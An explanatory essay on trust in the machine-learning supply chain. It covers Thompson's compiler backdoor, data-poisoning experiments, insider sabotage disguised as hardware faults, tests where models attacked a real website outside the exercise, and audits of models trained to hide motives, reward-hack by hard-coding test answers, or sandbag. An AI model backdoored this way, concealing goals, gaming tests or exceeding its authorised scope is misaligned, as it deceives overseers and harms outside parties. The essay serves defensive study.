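# Trust and Verification in the Making and Auditing of Machine-Learning Models

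## What has to be trusted when a machine-learning model is made?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer writes a learning procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the model's outputs fit the examples well enough. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. People gather and label text for these models, engineers write the training code, volunteers maintain the libraries that the code calls, testers score the result, and a company runs it for customers. These people, and the data, code, hardware and services they supply, make up the *model supply chain*. Anything passed from one stage to the next is an *artefact*, such as a dataset, a training script, a file of weights or a table of test scores.

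To trust someone, as the term is used here, is to rely on their work or word without checking it. Anyone who uses a model does this a great deal. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) took 48 open-source projects that a working AI system might plausibly combine and counted the software they depend on. They found 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, not including any training data.

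### One model, from raw text to running service

Most companies publish little about how they make their models, so the clearest example comes from a research institute, the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models for which the institute released the data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with the final weights. The largest model has 32 billion weights.

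The team first gathered web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories and removed duplicates. It then drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text) from the cleaned pool of 9 trillion. Anyone who uses the resulting dataset relies on the people who chose the sources and wrote the filters. Those people rely in turn on the sources, which can change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a crawling service may alter how it removes duplicates, and that the change will affect every dataset built from it, unnoticed unless somebody recorded the state of the source at the time.

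Raw text needs no labels because the model learns from it by predicting the next token, but later stages of training do need them. Annotators or other programs attach a correct answer, a ranking or a quality score to each example, following written instructions and some rule for settling disagreements. For Olmo 3, the later datasets include worked examples with long chains of reasoning, contrasting answers to the same request, and problems on which to practise. Many of the worked examples are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. Olmo 3's supply chain therefore includes other models, each with its own supply chain.

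Training turns the data into weights. The main run used 512 processors for nine and a half days and then 1,024 for another 35, with crashes and restarts. The team then did two shorter runs side by side on selected material, merged the results, and trained the merged model on long documents. Each stage passes on *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the weights.

After the main training, the team tuned the model to reason step by step and answer requests. This tuning had three parts: imitating the worked examples, learning from the contrasting answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a scoring rule rewards good attempts. During tuning, the team made choices that leave little trace in the final file. For example, in the imitation stage they tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating the results, merging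 checkpoints and confirming which checkpoint to use.

Evaluation scores are artefacts too, since buyers and managers act on them. Ettinger and colleagues state that they set some tests aside and did not run the base model on them before release. An outsider can rerun the tests to confirm the scores, but has to trust that nobody ran the model on them early.

Deployment is the last step, and different people often handle it. A company that serves a model may round its weights to lower precision to save memory, add filters around it and write standing instructions for it. The model can then behave differently for customers than it did when testers scored it, even though its name hasn't changed.

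Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that would come to $2.75 million, excluding the experiments on smaller models that produced the training recipe. Repeating the whole run to check it would cost a similar amount, even though the model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### What a buyer can learn from the weights

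A buyer of ordinary software can, in principle, find out what it does in two ways. A competent person can read the source code, and if the maker publishes it, anyone can rebuild the program and compare the result with the copy on sale. The comparison uses a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same file, matching digests show that the product came from that source, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering or error.

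Few buyers check what they are sold. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) estimates that almost nobody checks distributed Linux programs against their source code. But the possibility of a check still discourages sellers from cheating, because one suspicious customer is enough to expose them.

Both ways fail for weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour follows from logic that someone wrote down, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers. A buyer cannot tell from reading those numbers what the model will do when a customer mentions a particular company or date.

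Rebuilding fails because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In training, thousands of processors add up their contributions in an order that varies from run to run, and the differences compound. Two runs of the same recipe therefore end in different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible, which describes ordinary practice but is slightly too strong, because engineers can force a fixed order if they accept slower training. Comparing digests of the weights can prove that two people hold the same file, but it gives no evidence of how the file was made.

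Models are much easier to study when their developers publish the training data and checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) investigates how later tuning changes language models. The researchers included the OLMo models and a Swiss-built family called Apertus because the training data was public, and for three base models they could follow the change checkpoint by checkpoint. They still had to trust the developers' statement that the published data and checkpoints are the ones that produced the final weights. Buyers of most models get only a file of weights or an internet connection to a service, plus a *model card*, the maker's own description of the product. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take model cards at face value, because nothing stops a publisher from lying in one.

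### Thompson's compiler

The worry that a product may differ from its published recipe is older than machine learning on this scale. Its classic statement is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a three-page lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson showed how a program could contain a secret entrance even though its source code was clean. The entrance is inserted by the *compiler*, the tool that translates source code into the form a machine runs. He built up the attack in three steps.

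He started with the programming puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program is possible, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

Next he showed that a compiler can contain information that its source does not. The C compiler is written in C, and an older version compiles each new one. Suppose the programmers want a new symbol, "\v", to stand for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so they write the number 11 into the source, compile it, and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", and each compiler will pass the number on to the next version it compiles.

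The last step combines the two. Thompson altered the compiler to add a second password, known to him, whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the changes from the source. Every later compiler built from the clean source still contained both changes, and every login program it compiled accepted his password.

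Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Checking the source is no protection if the tool that builds from it is corrupt, and checking that tool's source raises the same question about the tool that built it, so the user eventually has to trust a toolmaker. He noted that he could have used an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode, and that hidden code is harder to find at lower levels. In the lecture's subtitle he suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that it is free of hidden code.

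Thompson's compiler was a working program. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* prints its 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, which Thompson supplied on request. Around 1975, he let another Unix group, PWB, obtain a copy of the compiler. The group noticed that something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself.

In software, the regress can mostly be resolved. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* proposes using a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case, the checker uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the source accurately represents that compiler. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible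 ways, and the defender chooses the second one, possibly after the attack. Wheeler notes that a compiler that passes may still be malicious, but the malicious code must then be in the source, where a reader can find it.

That remedy fails for a model for two reasons. It needs a build step that gives the same output every time, which ordinary training does not. It also requires the checker to inspect the source, which for a model means trillions of tokens of text whose joint effect nobody can work out by reading. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a *backdoor* (hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions) is harder to find in a neural network than in compiled machine code. Someone with the right skills could find Thompson's alteration in the machine code, but nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer a neural network.

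### The same links, in software and in models

Attackers on real software rarely need the self-reproduction in Thompson's attack. The best-known case came to light in 2020 and involved SolarWinds, a company whose Orion product many organisations ran on their networks. According to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a guide from a project that sets security levels for software builds, the attacker broke into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. *SLSA Deep Dive*, a blog post by a developer called kt, describes how the implant replaced one source file with a doctored version when a build started and restored the original afterwards. As in Thompson's attack, reviewers could have read every line in the repository and found nothing. The company signed the compromised software with its genuine certificate, and it went out to more than 18,000 organisations.

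Meiklejohn and colleagues extend the comparison to models. Training data corresponds roughly to some of a program's dependencies, the outside components it builds on. Training code corresponds to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package that users download. The software cases below come from SLSA, and the model cases come from Meiklejohn and colleagues.

| Link in the chain | Software case | Model case |
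|---|---|---|
| Dependencies; for models, data and frameworks | event-stream: an attacker who controlled a harmless component published a malicious version of it | Attacks on the training frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, some through their own dependencies |
| Build; for models, the training run | SolarWinds: an implant on the build platform | ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with training, according to press reports of October 2024 |
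| Publication | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file | Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models |
| The user's choice | Browserify: an attacker uploaded a malicious package with a similar name | Attackers uploaded models that imitated those of reputable organisations |

The examples in the model column are weaker evidence than they look. The leaked tokens created an opening for an attack, and the ByteDance affair is the only compromise of a real training run that the paper documents. The paper also raises objections to its own proposals: open models may have more urgent problems, the tools may still be changing too fast to settle on protections, and the remedies may cost too much. It responds that signing models is inexpensive and that the sharing sites could adopt it now. Signing would help protect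 models at publication, but it would not have stopped the ByteDance intern, who interfered with training.

The comparison with software is weakest at the training run, which can't readily be checked by repeating it and comparing the results, as a software build can. Cesarano and Monperrus list verifiability first among four properties that AI supply chains lack. The others are versioning, observability and traceability.

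### Error, carelessness and tampering

The cases so far are mostly attacks, but a model can also go wrong without anyone intending it. Someone may make an *honest error* while doing the job in good faith. Someone may be *careless under pressure* and skip the right procedure because a deadline is close or because nothing bad happened last time. Or someone may *tamper*, changing an artefact on purpose and hiding the change. The tamperer may be an intruder or an *insider*, an employee or contractor with legitimate access.

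Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that underlay the image generator Stable Diffusion. They do not suggest that anyone put the material there to harm the dataset. Whether its presence was an error or carelessness depends on how much screening one thinks the compilers should have done.

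The line between tampering and the rest matters more, because a tamperer reacts to the check. An ordinary mistake does not move out of the way when someone looks for it. Thompson's code did: it switched itself off whenever a programmer asked the compiler to print its intermediate text, where the insertion would have been visible. A test suite that catches nearly every accidental fault may therefore catch no deliberate ones, if the person responsible knows what is in it. (It was an accidental fault, the growing file, that gave Thompson away.)

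Anyone who wants more than trust can check the person, the process or the product. Checks on the person include background screening, references and a record of past work; Thompson's subtitle suggests this approach. Checks on the process examine how the work is done. SLSA's example is SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code redirected cryptocurrency to himself, a change that review by a second person could have caught. Checks on the product involve testing, reading or rebuilding the artefact itself. Checking the person doesn't rule out mistakes by a trustworthy engineer, and a well-run process doesn't help if the organisation running it is dishonest. By its own account, SLSA has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software. Product checks are the most direct but, for model weights, the least developed.

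Much of the evidence for these checks takes the form of records. *Provenance* is the record of where an artefact came from and what was done to it. If the build record for compiled software is lost, an engineer can in principle regenerate it by building again. Rerunning ordinary training does not recover a lost record in this way, so the record made at the time is the only full account. An *attestation* is a signed statement about how someone produced or tested an artefact, bound to that artefact's digest so that nobody can move it to another file. SLSA's *Software attestations* treats this as a generalisation of the plain digital signature, which covers only the file. An attestation can also state, for example, which dataset and code the signer used to train a model. Both show who made the statement but not whether it is true, and an intruder who controls the training cluster can obtain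 a valid attestation for a sabotaged model.

*Verification* means establishing a claim from evidence, using a check that would fail if the claim were false and that does not rely on the word of the person making it. Rebuilding a program and comparing digests is verification. So is *re-execution* of part of a training run, if the checker can say how close the results should be. An *audit* is broader. Someone other than the maker examines a product or an organisation against a stated standard and reports a judgement. Auditors verify what they can and rely on interviews, documents and samples for the rest, so an audit usually moves some of the trust from the maker to the auditor.

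Both practices depend on a second party being independent of the first, but "independent" has two meanings that are easily confused. Two workers or programs have *failure independence* if one's failure on a case doesn't make the other's failure on that case more likely. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their failures are independent, both miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. If they always miss the same faults, which is called a *common-mode failure*, the figure stays at one in ten. Wheeler's method requires a compiler of different origin because it relies on something close to failure independence.

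*Auditor independence* means that the auditor has no personal motive to please the organisation under audit, because their income, career and friendships do not depend on it. An independent firm may still miss the same faults as the developer if it runs the same public tests. Two colleagues at the same organisation may reliably catch each other's mistakes by using different methods, yet both keep quiet about a fault that would delay the launch.

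## Whom does each stage depend on, and what happens when they err or cheat?

People can catch only the faults they are in a position to see, and at some stages of model-making hardly anyone is in that position. A wrong label among millions of right ones may never be reread, but thousands of people will see the effects of a bad instruction to a public chatbot on the first day.

### Gathering and labelling data

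A model depends first on the engineers who pick its data sources and write the filters, and on the annotators, many of them outside contractors, who label examples. It also depends on everyone who writes on the public web, most of whom don't know they are taking part.

Few of these people's judgements are checked. No one could have read everything the Olmo 3 team left out of its training mix, for instance. Labels are somewhat easier to check, because a second annotator can label the same example and disagreements will expose slips. But both annotators work from the same instructions, so if those are wrong, both will make the same mistakes. A filter that removed a regional dialect as spam would leave the model poor at that dialect, and its speakers would probably be the first to notice, after the model's release.

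Outright loss of data is easier to notice, though even that can take hours. In September 2024 an algorithm engineer at a Beijing technology company logged in to a server cluster that his department had given up. He found none of its files there, used full administrator rights to delete another department's directory, and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later, after it had erased 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models that the company's games department had built. According to a Hong Kong news report, *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), he claimed to have thought the data useless. Prosecutors argued that he was clearing space to run an outsider's model on the company's machines. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. The maintenance staff would have been unable to tell that morning whether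 he had been careless or malicious. Investigators later determined which it was from his messages to the outsider.

A patient attacker would leave the existing training data in place and add examples that change what the model learns, which researchers call *data poisoning*. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make bigger models safer, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

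They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, got half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times with different random seeds. The poisoned documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured the output's *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable, on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

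The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. One possible reason that 250 were still enough is that larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but also learn from fewer examples, and these two effects cancel out.

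The team then tried other behaviours. In one experiment they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another they poisoned the later tuning, or *fine-tuning*, of two finished models so that the models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. For one of the two models, this held even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

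The researchers acknowledge several limits to these results. They chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it without further tuning, but it would be of little use to an attacker. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training would survive the realistic safety training that follows, and in the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, whose staff took part, says in its summary that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set. Still, percentages seem to be a poor guide to safety. In these experiments, a developer who could vouch for 99.99% of the data would leave room for many times the poisoned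 text the attack needed. Ordinary tests would also be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

At least one such attack is claimed to have happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat assessment written for US policymakers, reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way for users to get around its safeguards. The paper calls this proof that such attacks already happen. Its source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim deserves some caution.

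Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about the smaller, mostly private datasets used in fine-tuning. An insider can read the developer's filters first and write examples that pass them, while an outsider who poisons the web can't control what gets through. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet these datasets less strictly than web data. Even where screening exists, it may not help much. In one experiment they cite, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it was told exactly how the poisoning worked and what it was for.

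### Running the training

Training depends on a smaller group: the engineers who write the code, the staff who keep the machines running, and the researchers who choose the settings. The work behind their judgements is expensive to repeat. Another team could redo the Olmo 3 comparison of learning rates, for instance, but it would have to pay for the computing time.

Some mistakes at this stage change the model without causing a crash. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 post in which Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt argued that Anthropic had repeatedly and accidentally trained against its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Developers read this text for signs of bad behaviour. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write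 reasoning that looks good, which would make the text much less useful for detecting bad behaviour.

The best-known case of deliberate interference involved an intern at ByteDance. In October 2024 the company said that it had dismissed him that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, and that online reports of the damage were exaggerated (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus expenses and a public apology (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

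Two years later, the two sides agree that the former intern, Tian Keyu, interfered, but they differ on nearly everything else. Tian gave his version on a podcast in October 2026 and admitted stopping another intern's programs. The same day, former colleagues published a long technical report that contradicts him. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) goes through that report and warns that it is one side's account, to which Tian had not yet replied. The court of first instance found a breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away his wages as an intern, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. ByteDance has appealed, and ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the second hearing is pending.

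| | ByteDance, in TechNode | Former colleagues, in Huxiu and ifeng | The intern, in 杨 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | March to 30 July 2024, when they caught him in the act | About five times in some ten days |
| What he did | Tampered with code | Ran scripts that disguised the damage as hardware trouble and avoided monitoring | Had a chatbot write a program that stopped or stalled jobs |
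| What it affected | A research project in one team, no official projects | Two projects for about four months, one of them important to company strategy | Another intern's jobs |

Tian says he acted because the other intern kept stopping colleagues' programs and managers did nothing. His former colleagues object that the first project to suffer used fewer than 100 processors, so nobody was monopolizing the cluster then, and that the methods they describe wasted computing power without freeing it for anyone. Their argument is strong if their technical findings are right. ifeng found that the backgrounds of the people who signed the document fit, which supports their claim to be witnesses but doesn't establish what happened on the machines.

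If the colleagues' account is accurate, even people working closely with a model may not notice that someone is cheating. Long training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and the main Olmo 3 run had crashes and restarts. Sabotage that looks like machine instability can therefore keep researchers and support staff busy for months before anyone suspects a person. The colleagues also allege, according to ifeng, that he once gave the team a publicly available image model to test and passed it off as the product of his own project. If so, the testers did not realise at the time whose model it was.

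Banerjee and Aarne are fairly unconcerned about direct changes to the weights at this stage. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and record each one's error on held-back data, so crude damage shows up as a sudden jump in error. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole file with a model trained elsewhere, and recommend signed checkpoints to guard against that. Their study doesn't cover bugs planted in the training system to slow a project down, as in the ByteDance case, although they consider such attacks quite plausible.

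### Testing

Evaluators decide which tests to run, which tools to give the model and what counts as a pass. A mistake can raise or lower the score, and faulty benchmarks distort the scores of every model tested on them. Another team can in principle rerun a test for much less than the cost of training. But a developer often hires a specialist because it lacks the test or the skill, and then takes the specialist's set-up on trust.

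In the summer of 2026, mistakes in outside testing affected people who had no part in it. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Irregular, a security company, was running exercises in which a model searches a simulated network for a hidden piece of information. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one exercise, the target's invented name was also the address of a real website, and the model attacked that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

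Both errors were ordinary. Someone had left a connection open, and nobody had checked whether a made-up name was already in use. Either error alone would have done little harm. OpenAI notes that the model did not have to break out of anything. As of OpenAI's 4 August account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. Irregular paused the tests and informed the affected parties.

It also told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment. Meta and Google have also named Irregular as the contractor. Competing companies can thus be affected by the same tester's mistakes, so their evaluations are not fully independent evidence of how models behave under test.

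The second incident had a different cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had listed which simulated networks were in scope but had not said what the models could and could not do on the open internet, which it thinks may have contributed to the incident. The evaluation began on 25 July. Three days later, the institute's own monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They counted 19 events in which models had gone outside the exercise, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another developer. The developers learned of the problem from the institute.

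### Putting the model into service

After release, a model's behaviour also depends on the operators who write its standing instructions, set its filters and prepare the weights for serving. Changing the instructions requires no training, and few people may see the change before it takes effect. Within minutes, one person with the right access can alter what millions of users read.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said publicly that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and had got around the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. xAI did not say who had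 made the change or why, and although the replies are on public record, the explanation for them comes only from the company.

Users spotted the problem within hours because the replies were plainly out of place. They would have had far less evidence if the new instruction had slightly slanted only the answers to a few political questions.

Sometimes there are no outside users to notice problems. Delaney and colleagues point out that AI companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During that time, only employees can see what the model does, and they are using it on the company's own code and research.

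### Sabotage, subversion and who might attempt them

Banerjee and Aarne divide deliberate attacks on a model by the attacker's goal. In *model sabotage*, the attacker wants to make the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. In *model subversion*, the attacker wants the model to work for them.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. A *systematic bias*, for example towards a government's view of the world, shows up whenever someone asks about the subject, so evaluators can find it by asking often enough, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A *basic backdoor* stays dormant until its trigger appears. A model with a *sophisticated secret loyalty* would need no trigger, because it would look for chances to serve the attacker and try to hide that. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable of this last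 form but may be soon.

The division matters because different people are in a position to notice each kind. Sabotage lowers a model's scores, which developers already watch closely for commercial reasons, but a model with a well-made backdoor scores as well as a clean one. Excellent quality control could therefore protect a company well against sabotage but hardly at all against subversion.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, since they have the money, the hacking tools and the means to recruit employees. The risk of being identified is their main deterrent. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business, but also mention junior engineers, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. They think terrorist organisations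 are also moderately likely to try, but would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Their fourth group is AI systems whose goals have diverged from their developers' intentions. They leave out criminals seeking money, for whom ransom and theft pay better.

These rankings are based on motive and means because there are too few known incidents to base them on counts. The two insider cases above fit the scheme only loosely, since neither has been shown to involve a foreign government or an ideology. One man wanted to use his employer's machines for someone else's project, and the other was angry about how a colleague treated people who shared a cluster. Controls designed to catch spies may also catch such people, but a developer that looks only for spies could overlook them.

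### When the skilled worker is an AI system

AI now does a growing part of this work, writing code as well as training examples. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Banerjee and Aarne put AI's share of new code at major technology companies at 25–30%, citing remarks by the heads of Microsoft and Google. They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and reported that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025.

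All these figures come from companies that sell AI or from their employees, and there is no agreed way of counting. They also omit how much of the code a competent person read before it was accepted, which matters most for trust. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still review every line, or have AI write half and review none of that half. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much AI-written code enters production systems without human review, which systems the models can change, and whether the models can widen their own access.

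The guide treats employees and AI systems as two sources of the same danger, since either could corrupt the training code, practice problems, synthetic data or tests for the next model. An employee with access to a capable internal model is also more dangerous than one without, and the model itself is worth stealing. The guide covers only intentional or goal-directed harm, not incompetence, such as when a model writes wrong code because the task is beyond it. Such errors may well be the more common problem, and one model working for a hundred teams can make the same mistake in all of them, whereas a hundred programmers would make different mistakes.

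How far AI systems might also cheat is more contested. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models probably lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to tamper with a successor's training on their own initiative. The AISI incidents cast a little doubt on that judgement, because the models acted on real outside services without authorisation and when the task did not require it. But they were still trying to finish the exercise they had been set, which is very different from pursuing a hidden goal of their own.

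A model that writes training code and examples for the next model could pass an alteration on to it, much as Thompson's compiler passed its alteration on to every later compiler built with it. The engineers who review the model's work see only the code and data it produces.

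## Can inspecting the finished model replace trust in its makers?

A buyer who can't vouch for all these people might hope to examine the model itself instead, since it hardly matters who had access to the cluster if the weights are clean. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of inspection. In *black-box* inspection, the auditor gives the model inputs and studies the outputs, as any customer could. In *white-box* inspection, the auditor analyses what happens inside the model, which requires the weights.

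### Testing from outside

Black-box testing works well for anything a model does often. A model that flatters everyone will do so in the first conversation, but rare behaviour is much harder to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in ten million, and testers try a million random inputs of the kind customers send. The chance that they miss the behaviour is 0.9999999^1,000,000, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing it, they would need about 30 million tests. A model handling 100 million such requests a day would misbehave about ten times daily.

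Testing is less likely to reveal a behaviour that somebody planted, because that person can choose a trigger that ordinary messages almost never contain. For instance, the trigger could be one of the roughly 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters. A model that passes a million tests is unlikely to misbehave often on inputs like the ones tested, but the tests don't show what it does with a kind of input that nobody tried.

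Skilled testers improve their chances of finding problems by choosing inputs likely to expose them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. The paper's own test prompts gave no sign of this, but another team had found it with a large automated search for prompts that make models behave unexpectedly. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. That is mildly reassuring, but such prompts may exist among those the search didn't try.

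### Reading the internals

Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights, so white-box tools mostly work on *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a text. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, breaks these lists down into recurring features. A person or another model then infers what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly.

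A newer tool describes a model's activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They reward descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation close to the original. In the versions they evaluated, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the real ones.

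This training never checks whether the descriptions are true, and some are false. For instance, they may mention phrases that don't appear in the text. A reader can catch this mistake by looking at the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. It looks like an honest error, and inspection helped find it. But the team already knew about the odd behaviour and had the training data to look through.

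### The hidden-objective experiment

The best-known blind test of these methods is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. It uses an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. A single hidden motive explained all of them, and an auditor had to identify it to win. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the motive as reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring used in training. Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to conceal this motive, but three of the four human teams found it.

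People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents as the auditors. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to stick to their first hypothesis, and the win rate rose to 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had developed them on the same game.

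The winning agents depended on the interpretability tools and on a search tool that finds training documents by meaning. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd habits back to the training data that caused them. When it then withheld the data, agents with the new plain-English tool found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, while agents with other interpretability tools found it in less than 3%. The set-ups differ too much to compare the two studies' figures directly, but auditors clearly did much worse without the data.

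### How later audits did

A single model with one planted behaviour is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours using four different training methods. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

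With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under audit continued as plain text. White-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest models but, on average, slightly lowered it on the models whose makers had trained them most heavily not to confess. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

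The agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were closely related to this behavior, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

An auditor can also see faults that aren't there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which two of five models deliberately did worse on tests than they could. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three normal ones. With more access and up to 80 further hours, they got two right, which is still worse than guessing. The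 game had only one audit team, so it doesn't show how auditors perform in general, but the model-makers were trying to fool the team, as a dishonest developer would.

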